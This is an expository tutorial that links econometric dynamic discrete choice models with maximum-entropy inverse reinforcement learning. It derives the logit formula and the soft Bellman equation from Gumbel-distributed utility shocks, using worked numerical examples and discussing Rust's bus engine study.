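# From type-I extreme-value utility shocks to the log-sum-exp soft Bellman equation

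## Sequential choice and why optimal behaviour looks random

Dynamic discrete choice models are econometric models of people who repeatedly choose from a short list of actions, with each choice affecting the situations they face later. For example, a worker might decide every year whether to retire, or a manager might decide every month whether to replace a machine. The econometrician tries to infer people's preferences from a record of their situations and choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version of this task, in which researchers look for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour, often an expert's. The two fields developed independently, but their standard models use the same formula for the probability of an action and the same recursive equation for the value of a situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat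 and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures and the match between them.

Economists mostly want the preferences to predict what people would do under untried rules, and who would gain. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other taxes. Rawat and Rust report that, in these simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, bring in more revenue from cars, and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

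In reinforcement learning, a researcher trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. That works for chess, where the reward is winning, but the reward for cleaning a table is hard to write down. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem of inferring the reward from behaviour. They wanted to teach machines skills from an expert's example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing. Barnes and colleagues later used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust report that this improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent, and they know of no larger published application.

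Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls economics an "inference culture" and reinforcement learning a "control culture". Inverse reinforcement learning does not quite fit this division, since Ng and Russell's second use for it is scientific. The two fields also use "policy" differently. To an economist it means a tax or a regulation, while in reinforcement learning it means the rule by which an agent picks actions, which is the sense needed for the mathematics. Similarly, an engineer usually specifies a reward, whereas an economist has to estimate utility.

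### The Markov decision process

Both fields describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. Each period the agent sees the state s, picks an action a from the set A(s) available in that state, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The agent discounts future rewards by a factor β, between 0 and 1, per period. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

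A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it puts probability 1 on a single action everywhere. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards,

E[ r(s₀,a₀) + β r(s₁,a₁) + β² r(s₂,a₂) + … ].

Let V(s) be the largest sum attainable from state s. The best plan from s must consist of some first action followed by the best plan from wherever that action leads, so V satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

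V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. The expression in square brackets is the choice-specific value Q(s,a), the value of taking a now and behaving optimally afterwards. Hence V(s) is the largest of the Q(s,a), and an optimal action is one that attains it.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so it is not obvious that a solution exists or is unique. Suppose we apply the right-hand side to two guesses at V and track the largest gap between them across states. Averaging over next states cannot widen this gap, and multiplying by β shrinks it. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen it either, because a maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Each application therefore reduces the gap to at most β times its previous size, so repeating the step from any starting guess converges to a single solution,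 slowly if β is close to 1. The argument requires measuring distance by the largest gap across states, but Rawat and Rust name the Euclidean norm here, for which the inequality can fail.

A very small problem is enough to see all this at work. Each period an agent may accept an offer worth 1, after which nothing more happens and the value is 0. Or the agent may wait, receive 0, and face the same offer next period. Let β = 0.5. Only one state involves a decision, the one in which the offer is open, and writing V for its value gives

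Q(accept) = 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1,
Q(wait) = 0 + 0.5V,
V = max(1, 0.5V).

The solution is V = 1, so waiting is worth 0.5 and the agent accepts at once. Applying the equation repeatedly from a bad guess such as V = 10 gives 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then 1, where the value stays.

### Why the best policy is deterministic

Suppose an agent randomizes in some state and behaves optimally afterwards. The value of doing so is the average of the Q(s,a), weighted by the probabilities π(a|s), and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. It equals the largest only if all the probability rests on actions that tie for first place. If one action is strictly best, any randomizing costs something. In the accept-or-wait problem, an agent who accepts with probability q every period gets

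V = q + (1 − q) × 0.5V, that is, V = 2q/(1 + q),

which rises steadily from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1. Accepting half the time yields 2/3.

Ties occur only by coincidence, and a slight change in the rewards breaks them. This is what the literature means by calling the optimal policy "generically" deterministic. Suppose the offer is worth w instead of 1. The agent accepts at once if w is positive, waits forever if w is negative, and is indifferent only if w is exactly 0.

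Now suppose that w is unknown and that ten people face the offer, of whom seven accept and three wait. Maximum likelihood, a standard method, estimates w as the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. The likelihood is a product with one factor π(a|s) for each recorded choice, and under a deterministic policy each factor is either 1 or 0. The three decisions to wait have probability zero if w is positive, and the seven acceptances have probability zero if w is negative. The likelihood is therefore zero at every w except w = 0, where any mixture of accepting and waiting is optimal and the model predicts nothing. More data will not help, because a single choice that the policy rules out makes the whole product zero.

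*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. If mileage since the last replacement is the whole state, and running costs rise with mileage, the optimal policy is to replace the engine once mileage reaches a threshold, so the probability of replacement is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. But in Zurcher's records, the mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,400 to 387,300. Differences between makes of bus do not account for this spread. Among the 37 GMC buses that the company bought in 1975, Zurcher replaced one engine at 121,300 miles, while five buses still had their original engines at more than 310,000.

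The usual remedy would be to compute the optimal action and add an error term. Rust rejected this as internally inconsistent, because the analyst derives the rule for an agent who optimizes and then fits it to one who departs from the optimum at random. An agent prone to errors should plan for them. If errors lead the agent to accept only half the time, the situation is worth 2/3, not the V = 1 that the analyst used to derive the rule. The analyst therefore has to include any randomness in the decision problem before solving it.

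### Payoffs that the observer cannot see

Econometricians put the randomness into what the observer does not know. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled judgements of physical stimuli as if people drew a scale of values at random and then picked whatever scored highest on it. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, sets out the general version, known as random utility. For a single choice, the payoff of action a is r(a) + ε(a), where the observer knows or can estimate r(a) but never sees the shock ε(a). The person sees both and takes the action with the highest total. To the observer, the probability of action a is

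Prob[ r(a) + ε(a) > r(b) + ε(b) for every other action b ].

Nobody in this account makes a mistake or deliberately randomizes. The formula also does not require one person's tastes to fluctuate. McFadden points out that a single subject who draws fresh utilities at each choice is formally equivalent to a series of people, sampled from a population, whose utilities differ but stay fixed. The second reading is the one conventional economists find comfortable.

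Rust extended the idea to sequences of choices by treating the shocks as part of the state. The agent sees the full state (s, ε) and follows a deterministic policy, but the observer sees only s. Averaging this policy over the possible ε gives the conditional choice probability π(a|s), which can lie strictly between 0 and 1. For Zurcher, ε would include whatever he knew about an engine that the odometer did not show. McFadden's static model is the special case in which actions have no effect on the next state, so future value is the same for every option and does not affect the choice.

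Future shocks matter to the agent as well as present ones. Return to the offer worth 1, and suppose it now carries a shock of +0.8 or −0.8, equally likely and drawn afresh each period, which the agent sees before choosing. Waiting carries no shock. Accepting is worth 1.8 on a good draw and 0.2 on a bad one. If the agent accepts on good draws and waits on bad ones, the value before the draw is

V = ½ × 1.8 + ½ × 0.5V, so V = 1.2.

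Waiting is then worth 0.6, which is between 0.2 and 1.8, so the plan is optimal. The observer sees the agent accept half the time. The offer is still worth 1 on average, but V has risen from 1 to 1.2, because the agent can turn down the bad draws.

Shocks this small do not fully solve the likelihood problem. If the offer had been worth 3, the agent would have accepted on either draw, and a single recorded wait would again have had probability zero. Econometricians therefore favour shocks that can take any value, so that every action has positive probability whatever the rewards are. Rust used the Gumbel distribution in the bus study, which has this property and also leads to simple formulas.

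### Policies that are themselves random

In inverse reinforcement learning, the difficulty came up with imperfect demonstrations. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, to predict drivers' routes and recommend good ones. Building on a method of Abbeel and Ng, they described each stretch of road by features such as its type and speed, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. They then looked for a policy whose expected feature totals equal the drivers'. Because the reward is linear in the features, such a policy earns as much on average as the drivers did, whatever the true weights are.

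*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) explains the problem with this: usually no truly optimal policy attains the required totals, while many random ones do. The offer, this time without shocks, illustrates both difficulties. Let the only feature be acceptance, discounted according to when it happens, and suppose the demonstrators accept with probability ½ in each period, which gives an expected total of 2/3. No deterministic plan produces that total, because each yields 1, ½, ¼ and so on, depending on the period in which it accepts, or 0 if it never does. But other random policies match the demonstrators' total, such as accepting with probability 2/3 in the first period and never afterwards, or accepting with probability 1/3 in the first period and otherwise for certain in the second.

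Ziebart and his co-authors choose the policy that matches the totals and otherwise has the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. For the offer, this means accepting with probability ½ every period. The 2008 paper applied this criterion to whole paths. The 2010 paper used causal entropy instead, which conditions each choice only on what the agent knows when making it.

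Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2010 method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately flawed attempts at hovering as demonstrations. A competing method, which looked for a cost function that would make the demonstrations optimal, performed badly because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched their features. The causal-entropy method recovered a cost function whose optimal controller did better than the demonstrations by the original standard. The demonstrations came from an optimal controller plus noise, so the test suited a method that models demonstrators as noisy optimizers, but it does show that requiring exact optimality can lead to poor results.

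There is some disagreement about whether this entropy belongs to the predictor or the agent. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, treats it as a rule for the predictor, who should match the purposeful side of the behaviour and stay as uncertain as possible about the rest. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models the demonstrator as maximizing return plus an entropy bonus, so the agent seeks randomness. Rawat and Rust read the machine-learning literature in this second way, and contrast its agent with the econometric agent, who always takes the single best action. It may not be possible to tell these two agents apart from their choices alone. A person who accepts the offer half the time could be responding to shocks of 0.8 in either direction, in which case their situation is worth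 1.2. The same choices could come from someone tossing a coin, whose expected discounted reward is 2/3.

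## Gumbel shocks and the logit formula in a single choice

In the random-utility model of a single choice, a person chooses the action with the highest total utility, r(a) + ε(a), from a finite list. We write x(a) in place of r(a) because the formulas below also hold when the number added to the shock is not a reward. If the shocks are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, we can write down the probability of each action, the expected utility of the best action, and the average shock on the chosen action.

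### The Gumbel distribution

A Gumbel variable with location δ and scale σ falls at or below z with probability

F(z) = exp(−exp(−(z − δ)/σ)).

Both minus signs matter. As z grows, the inner exponential shrinks to 0 and F rises to 1. As z falls, the inner exponential grows without limit and F drops to 0. Without the inner minus sign, F would fall as z rises, which no cumulative distribution function can do. Differentiating gives the density,

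f(z) = (1/σ) exp(−(z − δ)/σ) exp(−exp(−(z − δ)/σ)),

which peaks at δ and has a longer tail on the right than on the left. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, print the density without the factor 1/σ, which is correct only when σ is 1.

The literature uses confusingly different names for the distribution function F above. McFadden calls it "Weibull", as does Heckman (2023) in *Conditional Logit Models*, although statisticians now usually use that name for a different distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, calls it "double exponential", and Dagsvik (1996), in *Probabilistic Models for Qualitative Choice Behavior*, calls it "type III extreme value".

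To find the mean of a Gumbel variable, we can build it from an exponential one. Let Y be exponential with mean 1, so that Y exceeds y with probability exp(−y). Then −log Y is at most z exactly when Y is at least exp(−z), which has probability exp(−exp(−z)). So −log Y is Gumbel with location 0 and scale 1. Its mean is Euler's constant, about 0.5772, and its variance is π²/6 (here π is the number, not the policy). Multiplying by σ and adding δ gives a mean of δ + 0.5772σ and a variance of π²σ²/6. Shocks with mean zero therefore have location δ = −0.5772σ.

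### The best of several actions

Let M be the highest total utility on the list. M is at most m only if every action's total utility is at most m, and because the shocks are independent we can multiply the probabilities:

Prob[M ≤ m] = Π exp(−exp(−(m − x(a) − δ)/σ))
= exp(−Σ exp(−(m − x(a) − δ)/σ))
= exp(−exp(−(m − δ)/σ) × Σ exp(x(a)/σ)).

The last line uses the common scale. If each action had its own σ, the factor containing m would differ from one term to the next and would not come out of the sum. Now define

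L = σ log Σ exp(x(a)/σ),

so that the sum equals exp(L/σ). Substituting this in gives

Prob[M ≤ m] = exp(−exp(−(m − δ − L)/σ)).

This is the Gumbel distribution again, with the same scale and with location δ + L. The maximum of independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is thus another Gumbel variable, and the log-sum-exp of the utilities determines where it sits. Its mean is

E[M] = L + δ + 0.5772σ,

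which is simply L when the shocks have mean zero.

### The logit formula

The choice probability takes one more integral. Write w(a) = exp(x(a)/σ), let W be the sum of the w(a), and for any utility level u let t = exp(−(u − δ)/σ). The total utility of action a has density

(1/σ) w(a) t exp(−w(a) t)

at u, and every other action falls below u with probability exp(−(W − w(a)) t). Multiplying the two gives the density for the joint event that the person takes a and gets total utility u:

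(1/σ) w(a) t exp(−W t) = [ w(a)/W ] × [ (1/σ) W t exp(−W t) ].

The second bracket is the density of M, since the distribution function of M is exp(−W t) and this is its derivative with respect to u. A density integrates to 1, so integrating over u leaves only the first bracket:

π(a) = w(a)/W = exp(x(a)/σ) / Σ exp(x(b)/σ).

This is the logit formula. The location δ drops out because adding the same amount to every shock does not change which action is best.

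Dagsvik works through the same integral for σ = 1. Heckman derives the logit formula in two steps. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks with a common scale σ has the logistic distribution, with cumulative distribution function 1/(1 + exp(−z/σ)), which gives the choice probabilities for two actions. For more than two actions, Heckman then compares one action with the best of the others. The utility of that best alternative is also a Gumbel variable, so the two-action result applies.

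In the product of brackets, one factor depends only on which action the person takes and the other only on how much utility the person gets, so the action and the utility are independent. This holds even though an action with a low x(a) needs a favorable shock to be chosen. A proof by Holman and Marley, which Yellott reproduces, suggests an explanation. For each action, exp(−(x(a) + ε(a) − δ)/σ) is an exponential waiting time with rate w(a), and the highest utility corresponds to the shortest wait. We can picture one alarm clock per action, whose chance of ringing in the next second depends on w(a) but not on how long it has been silent. The person takes the action whose clock rings first. The clocks' relative chances of ringing next never change while they are silent, so the time of the first ring is independent of which clock rings.

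### The shock on the chosen action

Independence makes the average shock on the chosen action easy to find. Whichever action the person takes, expected total utility is E[M]. With mean-zero shocks that is L, so

x(a) + E[ε(a) | the person takes a] = L.

Taking logs in the logit formula gives σ log π(a) = x(a) − L. Therefore

E[ε(a) | the person takes a] = L − x(a) = −σ log π(a).

When the person takes a less likely action, its shock is larger on average, by exactly enough to offset its lower x(a).

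Take two actions with utilities 1 and 0, and let σ = 1. Then W = e + 1 = 3.718 and L = log 3.718 = 1.313.

| | Action with utility 1 | Action with utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Mean shock when the person takes it | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| Mean total utility when the person takes it | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| Mean shock when the person passes it over | −0.852 | −0.483 |

Each shock still averages zero over all occasions. For the first action, 0.731 × 0.313 and 0.269 × (−0.852) cancel. The person sees both shocks and tends to take an action when its shock is high, so the shock on the chosen action averages 0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313 = 0.582. This is also the entropy of the two probabilities. Adding the average utility of 0.731 gives the total of 1.313.

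Under this model, total utility has the same distribution among people who take the second action as among those who take the first. The two groups therefore do equally well on average, and an observer can't tell from the choice alone who did better.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves all four results in one lemma for shocks of scale 1. The lemma does not impose mean zero, so its formulas for the mean shocks and the expected maximum include an extra 0.5772. With location 0, for example, the mean shocks on the chosen action become 0.890 and 1.890, and the expected maximum becomes 1.890. The probabilities stay at 0.731 and 0.269.

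### Normal shocks

Thurstone's original model used normal shocks. The difference between two independent normal shocks is also normal, so if each has standard deviation s, the probability of the first action is the standard normal cumulative distribution function at (x(1) − x(2))/(s√2). This is the probit model. If the normal shocks have the same variance as the Gumbel shocks in the example, the first action has probability 0.709 instead of 0.731. Dagsvik writes that with two options, logit and probit are almost indistinguishable in most applications, but that they can differ at extreme values of the explanatory variables because the logistic distribution has slightly heavier tails.

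With those normal shocks, however, the average total utilities no longer match. The person gets 1.438 on average when they choose the first action and 1.069 when they choose the second. The formula −σ log π(a) for the mean shock on the chosen action also fails, so it does not hold in general for people who pick the best of several random payoffs.

With normal shocks and three or more actions, the choice probabilities have no closed form. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so Heckman's second step is unavailable. If the shocks are independent, each probability is a one-dimensional integral that can be evaluated numerically. But the main attraction of normal shocks is that they can be correlated, for instance when two options are similar. Each probability is then a nested integral whose dimension grows with the number of options. In 1976 McFadden judged the calculation elementary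 for three options, computationally demanding for four or five, and impractical beyond that. Computers have improved since, but a sequential model needs these probabilities and expected maxima at every state, so a formula is still very useful.

### From Luce's axiom to McFadden

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 without using shocks. His choice axiom implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list, which is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce proved that probabilities satisfying the axiom must have the form v(a)/Σ v(b) for some positive numbers v, and setting v(a) = exp(x(a)/σ) gives the logit formula. He also noted, as Adams and Messick had in 1957, that for pairs of options the axiom is equivalent to a version of Thurstone's model in which the difference between two shocks is logistic. He left open which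 shocks would produce such differences, and whether any would work for longer lists. Block and Marschak brought the subject into economics in 1960 and proved, without constructing one, that some joint distribution of shocks always reproduces Luce's probabilities. Holman and Marley found that independent Gumbel shocks reproduce them, in unpublished work that Luce and Suppes reported in 1965. McFadden came to the problem through the theories of Luce and Marschak and a practical question from Phoebe Cottingham about how to analyse decisions on highway routes. He wrote a program to estimate the logit model in 1965, and in *Conditional logit analyses of qualitative choice behavior* (1974) he published a proof of the converse, that independent and identically distributed shocks give Luce's probabilities only if they are Gumbel.

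### Do only Gumbel shocks give logit?

McFadden's 1976 survey states this converse without any technical condition. Yellott and Heckman both mention that the 1974 proof required the shock distribution to be "translation complete", which roughly means that the only function whose average is zero under every shifted copy of the distribution is the zero function. Yellott had independently proved a similar theorem in 1971, with a different condition on the density of the shocks. Both theorems also assume that the model matches Luce's axiom for lists of every length.

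Yellott (1977) assumes much less. The shocks are independent and identically distributed, their distribution does not depend on the utilities, and the utilities can be any real numbers. The difference between two shocks must have a distribution function that is continuous and strictly increasing on the whole real line, which rules out bounded shocks. Under these assumptions, Yellott proves that the model is equivalent to Luce's axiom for three options, and for every pair drawn from the three, if and only if the shocks are Gumbel, with any location and scale.

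Logit probabilities for every pair of actions do not imply that the shocks are Gumbel. Shocks drawn from the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, with the long tail on the left, give the same probabilities for any pair. Reversing the sign of both shocks reverses the sign of their difference, but this leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged because the logistic distribution is symmetric. The probabilities differ with a third action, also with utility 0, added to the earlier example. Logit then gives the first action a probability of e/(e + 2) = 0.576, while mirrored shocks give 0.617. The odds of the first action against the second were e to 1, or about 2.72, with only two actions. Adding the third leaves these odds unchanged under logit but raises them to 3.23 with mirrored shocks.

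The same asymmetry explains a puzzle that Luce found in 1959. If people pick their favourite option by highest total utility and their least favourite by lowest, Luce's axiom can hold for both kinds of choice only when people choose every option equally often. Picking the lowest total utility is the same as reversing every sign and picking the highest, but reversing the signs also mirrors the Gumbel shocks.

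Laha constructed a less obvious counterexample in 1964, a distribution that is neither Gumbel nor mirrored Gumbel but still gives logistic differences. The formula for its characteristic function fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. Still, it means that pairwise choice probabilities alone can't prove the shocks are Gumbel, even if we set aside mirror images.

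The reason is that choices among three options carry more information about the shocks than choices between two. The characteristic function c(t) of a shock is the expected value of exp(itε), where i is the square root of −1. It determines the distribution, and for each t it is a complex number with a size and an angle. Choices between two options depend only on the difference between two shocks, and the characteristic function of that difference is c(t)c(−t), which equals the squared size of c(t). The angles cancel, so distributions whose characteristic functions differ only in their angles give the same choice probabilities. With three options, the choices depend on two differences at once, whose joint characteristic function is c(s)c(t)c(−s − t). The angles affect this product, and if c is never zero, we can divide by it and recover the distribution up to a shift in location. Yellott's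 proof needs this condition for only one of the two distributions being compared. The Gumbel distribution satisfies it, so any distribution that gives the same three-option choice probabilities must also be Gumbel.

For other distributions, pairs can be enough to identify the shocks, and three options can be too few. Pairs are enough for normal shocks because, as Cramér proved in 1936, a sum or difference of independent variables is normal only if each of them is. Some distributions whose characteristic functions reach zero cannot be told apart even with three options. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* proves that for any number n, there are two distributions of different types that give the same choice probabilities for every list of up to n options but not for n + 1.

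Yellott also found a more intuitive condition that singles out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone may choose one drink from a tray with a coffee, a tea and a milk. Now suppose the tray holds k identical cups of each, and every cup has its own independent shock. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. With Gumbel shocks it does, because the utility of the best of k cups has the same distribution as that of a single cup, shifted by σ log k for all three drinks. With normal shocks, the best of k draws varies less and less as k grows, so the drink with the highest utility before shocks is eventually chosen almost every time. Yellott proved that, among models meeting his assumptions, only those with Gumbel shocks keep the probabilities unchanged for every number of distinct options and every k. Duplicating only one option, rather than all of them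 equally, does change the logit probabilities.

All these theorems assume that the shocks are independent, and uniqueness fails without that assumption. Adding the same random term, with any distribution, to the utility of every action leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The choice probabilities are therefore still logit, but the shocks are now correlated and in general no longer Gumbel.

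Garg and colleagues state a converse for sequential problems in a corollary in their appendix. It says that if the policy is a softmax (machine learning's name for the logit formula) and the agent follows the Bellman equation with independent, identically distributed shocks added to the reward, then the shocks must be Gumbel. In the proof, they cite McFadden's theorem, with translation completeness, and note that uniqueness holds in general for three or more actions. The corollary omits this restriction and is false for two actions, because mirrored Gumbel shocks also produce a softmax policy.

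It is also false with three actions if we read it, as its wording suggests, as a claim about a single decision problem. Suppose that in every state all three actions have the same reward and the same consequences. With independent normal shocks, the agent takes each action a third of the time, and a softmax over three equal values gives the same probabilities. The policy is therefore a softmax and the shocks satisfy every condition in the corollary, but they are not Gumbel. This example doesn't contradict Yellott's theorem, which requires one shock distribution to reproduce the logit formula at every possible set of utilities, not just at one.

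The corollary is correct if there are at least three actions and the softmax formula holds for all rewards with the same shock distribution. Yellott's theorem also refers to pairs of actions, but the formula for pairs follows because we can make one action's reward so low that the agent almost never takes it. Real data cover a limited range of rewards, so a good softmax fit is weak evidence that the shocks are Gumbel.

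## From one choice to many: additive separability and conditional independence

With Gumbel shocks, the logit formula holds for any numbers x(a) to which the agent adds the shocks. In a sequence of choices, x(a) would have to be the value of taking action a now, including its later consequences. But if the agent's future depends on the current shocks as well as on the observed state, this value varies with something the observer can't see. Rust's two assumptions, conditional independence and additive separability, prevent this and so reduce the decision in each state to a single random-utility choice.

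On *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm*, the web page for his estimation software, Rust explains that he wrote the bus study to illustrate a more theoretical paper. The bus study came out in 1987 and the theoretical paper in 1988. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes* (Rust 1985), a working-paper version of the theoretical paper, proves the main results that the bus study only states. Rawat and Rust list Rust's 1994 handbook chapter on these models among the key references.

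### The Bellman equation with the shocks included

Let u(s,ε,a) be the payoff of action a when the observed state is s and the shocks are ε. The Bellman equation on the full state (s,ε) is

V(s,ε) = max over a of [ u(s,ε,a) + β E[ V(s′,ε′) | s,ε,a ] ],

where the expectation uses the joint probability p(s′,ε′|s,ε,a) of the next state and the next shocks.

Rust points out two practical problems with this equation. First, most convenient shock distributions are continuous and unbounded, so a computer would need a grid of values for every shock as well as for s. The bus study divides mileage into 90 intervals, and only ten grid points for each of Zurcher's two shocks would turn those 90 states into 9,000. With five actions, the shock grid would need 100,000 points for every observed state. Second, the observer has to integrate over the shocks to work out how often each action is best, but ε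 appears inside the expectation, in a function that nobody knows until they have solved the equation.

### Conditional independence removes the shocks from the future

Conditional independence is the assumption that

p(s′,ε′|s,ε,a) = g(ε′|s′) p(s′|s,a).

Conditional independence combines two restrictions. First, given s and a, the current shocks do not affect the next observed state, s′. Second, the next period's shocks depend only on s′, so they can be related to this period's shocks only through s′. Shocks to different actions in the same period may still be correlated, and their distribution g may vary from state to state. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, state the two restrictions separately and strengthen the second by requiring the shocks to have the same distribution in every state.

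We can now take the expectation in the Bellman equation in two steps, first over ε′ and then over s′:

E[ V(s′,ε′) | s,ε,a ] = Σ p(s′|s,a) ∫ V(s′,ε′) g(ε′|s′) dε′ = Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Here V(s), with one argument, is the integrated value, the average of V(s,ε) over the shocks that can occur in state s. The current shocks do not appear on the right, so the continuation value depends on s and a alone. If we put this back into the Bellman equation and average both sides over ε, we get

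V(s) = ∫ max over a of [ u(s,ε,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] g(ε|s) dε.

The unknown is now one number for each observed state, 90 in the bus study. Averaging over the shocks also lets Rust apply the usual contraction theorem for bounded functions. The theorem does not apply to V(s,ε), because unbounded shocks make it unbounded, but V(s) is bounded as long as the rewards and the average size of the shocks are.

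Rust also gives a weaker assumption, under which the next shocks may depend on s and a as well as on s′. The current shocks still drop out of the continuation value. However, two people in the same state s′ may now face different shock distributions if their previous states or actions differed, so s′ alone no longer determines the choice probabilities. Adding the previous state and action to the state restores the original assumption.

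### Additive separability makes it a single choice

So far the payoff could be any function of s, ε and a. Additive separability is the assumption that it equals r(s,a) + ε(a), with one shock for each action. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s,ε) = max over a of [ Q(s,a) + ε(a) ], where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

This is McFadden's random-utility model with Q(s,a) in place of the reward. The agent looks arbitrarily far ahead, but the future affects today's choice only through Q(s,a), which the observer can calculate from r, p, g and β.

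For a general shock distribution, define

G(x|s) = ∫ max over a of [ x(a) + ε(a) ] g(ε|s) dε,

the expected utility of the best action when the utilities before shocks are x(a). McFadden calls G the social surplus function. The whole model then consists of three equations:

V(s) = G(Q(s,·)|s),
Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) G(Q(s′,·)|s′),
π(a|s) = ∂G(Q(s,·)|s) / ∂Q(s,a).

The third equation holds because raising Q(s,a) by a tiny amount raises the maximum by the same amount when the shocks make a the best action, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The average maximum therefore rises by that amount times the probability that a is best, which is π(a|s). Ties have probability zero because the shocks have a density. Rust credits this result to Williams and to Daly and Zachary, who found it for single choices in the late 1970s.

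Rust's 1985 version also lists positive homogeneity among the properties of G, which would mean that doubling every x(a) doubles G. This is false in general. For two actions with utility 0 and mean-zero Gumbel shocks of scale 1, G is log 2, or 0.693, and doubling both utilities leaves G unchanged. The proof of the three equations does not use this property, so the error does not affect them.

### Where the Gumbel distribution comes in

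The three equations hold for normal shocks, correlated shocks and many others, but someone usually has to compute G numerically. If the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and a common scale σ, we already know that the expected maximum is log-sum-exp and that the choice probabilities are logit. Hence

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ),
π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ).

Writing out Q(s,a) in the equation for V gives the soft Bellman equation,

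V(s) = σ log Σ exp( [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] / σ ),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The Gumbel assumption contributes only the formula for G.

We compare two shock distributions in the accept-or-wait problem. The offer is worth 1, β is 0.5, and both accepting and waiting now carry fresh shocks in each period while the offer is open. With mean-zero Gumbel shocks of scale 1, the equation is V = log(e + exp(0.5V)), which gives V = 1.598 and an acceptance probability of 0.550. With independent normal shocks of the same mean and variance, we solve V = G(1, 0.5V) using the normal G, which gives V = 1.636 and an acceptance probability of 0.540.

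Giving the shocks mean zero matters more here than in a single choice. Some course notes, including Conlon's *Single-agent dynamic optimization models* and Llull's *Dynamic discrete choice models*, set the location of the Gumbel shocks to 0. Llull drops the resulting 0.5772 from the expected maximum as irrelevant to the agent's choices. That is correct if the agent receives shocks in every period regardless of the action chosen, as in Llull's model, but not if one of the actions ends the problem. In the accept-or-wait problem, only an agent who waits gets another pair of shocks. Changing the location from −0.5772 to 0 therefore makes waiting more attractive and lowers the probability of accepting from 0.550 to 0.454.

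### How the likelihood splits

Suppose the observer has a record of one person's states and choices, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. We can always write its probability, given s₁, as a product in which each factor is conditional on everything that came before. Conditional independence shortens the conditions. The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Past choices may reveal something about past shocks, but they provide no information about the current shocks beyond what the current state provides. The likelihood is therefore

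π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

and its logarithm is a sum of choice terms, log π(a|s), plus a sum of transition terms, log p(s′|s,a). This split does not require additive separability or Gumbel shocks, which affect only the formula for π.

The transition terms do not involve the reward, so the observer can estimate the transition probabilities first, without solving a Bellman equation, and then hold them fixed while looking for the reward that best explains the choices. The order cannot be reversed, because Q(s,a) depends on p, so the choice terms depend on both the reward and p. Llull reports that four students replicated the bus study in this order. For the four newest groups of buses, they first estimated that in a month a bus stays in the same mileage interval with probability 0.33, moves up one interval with probability 0.66 and moves up two with probability 0.01.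 With these probabilities and a discount factor of 0.99, they then estimated the cost of replacing an engine at 9.75 times the shock scale σ. Two-step estimates are less precise than those from maximizing the full likelihood, but in large samples one further step of the optimization routine on the full likelihood makes up the difference.

### Shocks that last

Conditional independence excludes a shock that the agent draws once and keeps forever. Suppose that accepting carries such a shock, equally likely to be +2 or −2, and that waiting carries none. The offer is again worth 1 and β is 0.5, so accepting is worth either 3 or −1.

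If the shocks are fresh each period, an agent who accepts on good draws and waits on bad ones has

V = ½ × 3 + ½ × 0.5V, so V = 2.

Waiting is worth 1, which lies between −1 and 3, so this plan is optimal. Half of the people who still have the offer accept it each period.

If the shock is permanent, people who drew +2 accept at once. For people who drew −2, accepting is worth −1 at every date, so they wait forever. Half accept in the first period, as with fresh shocks, but no one who waits once ever accepts later. Leaving ties aside, that is true of any permanent shocks in this problem, because waiting leaves the full state (s,ε) unchanged and a deterministic policy then selects the same action again.

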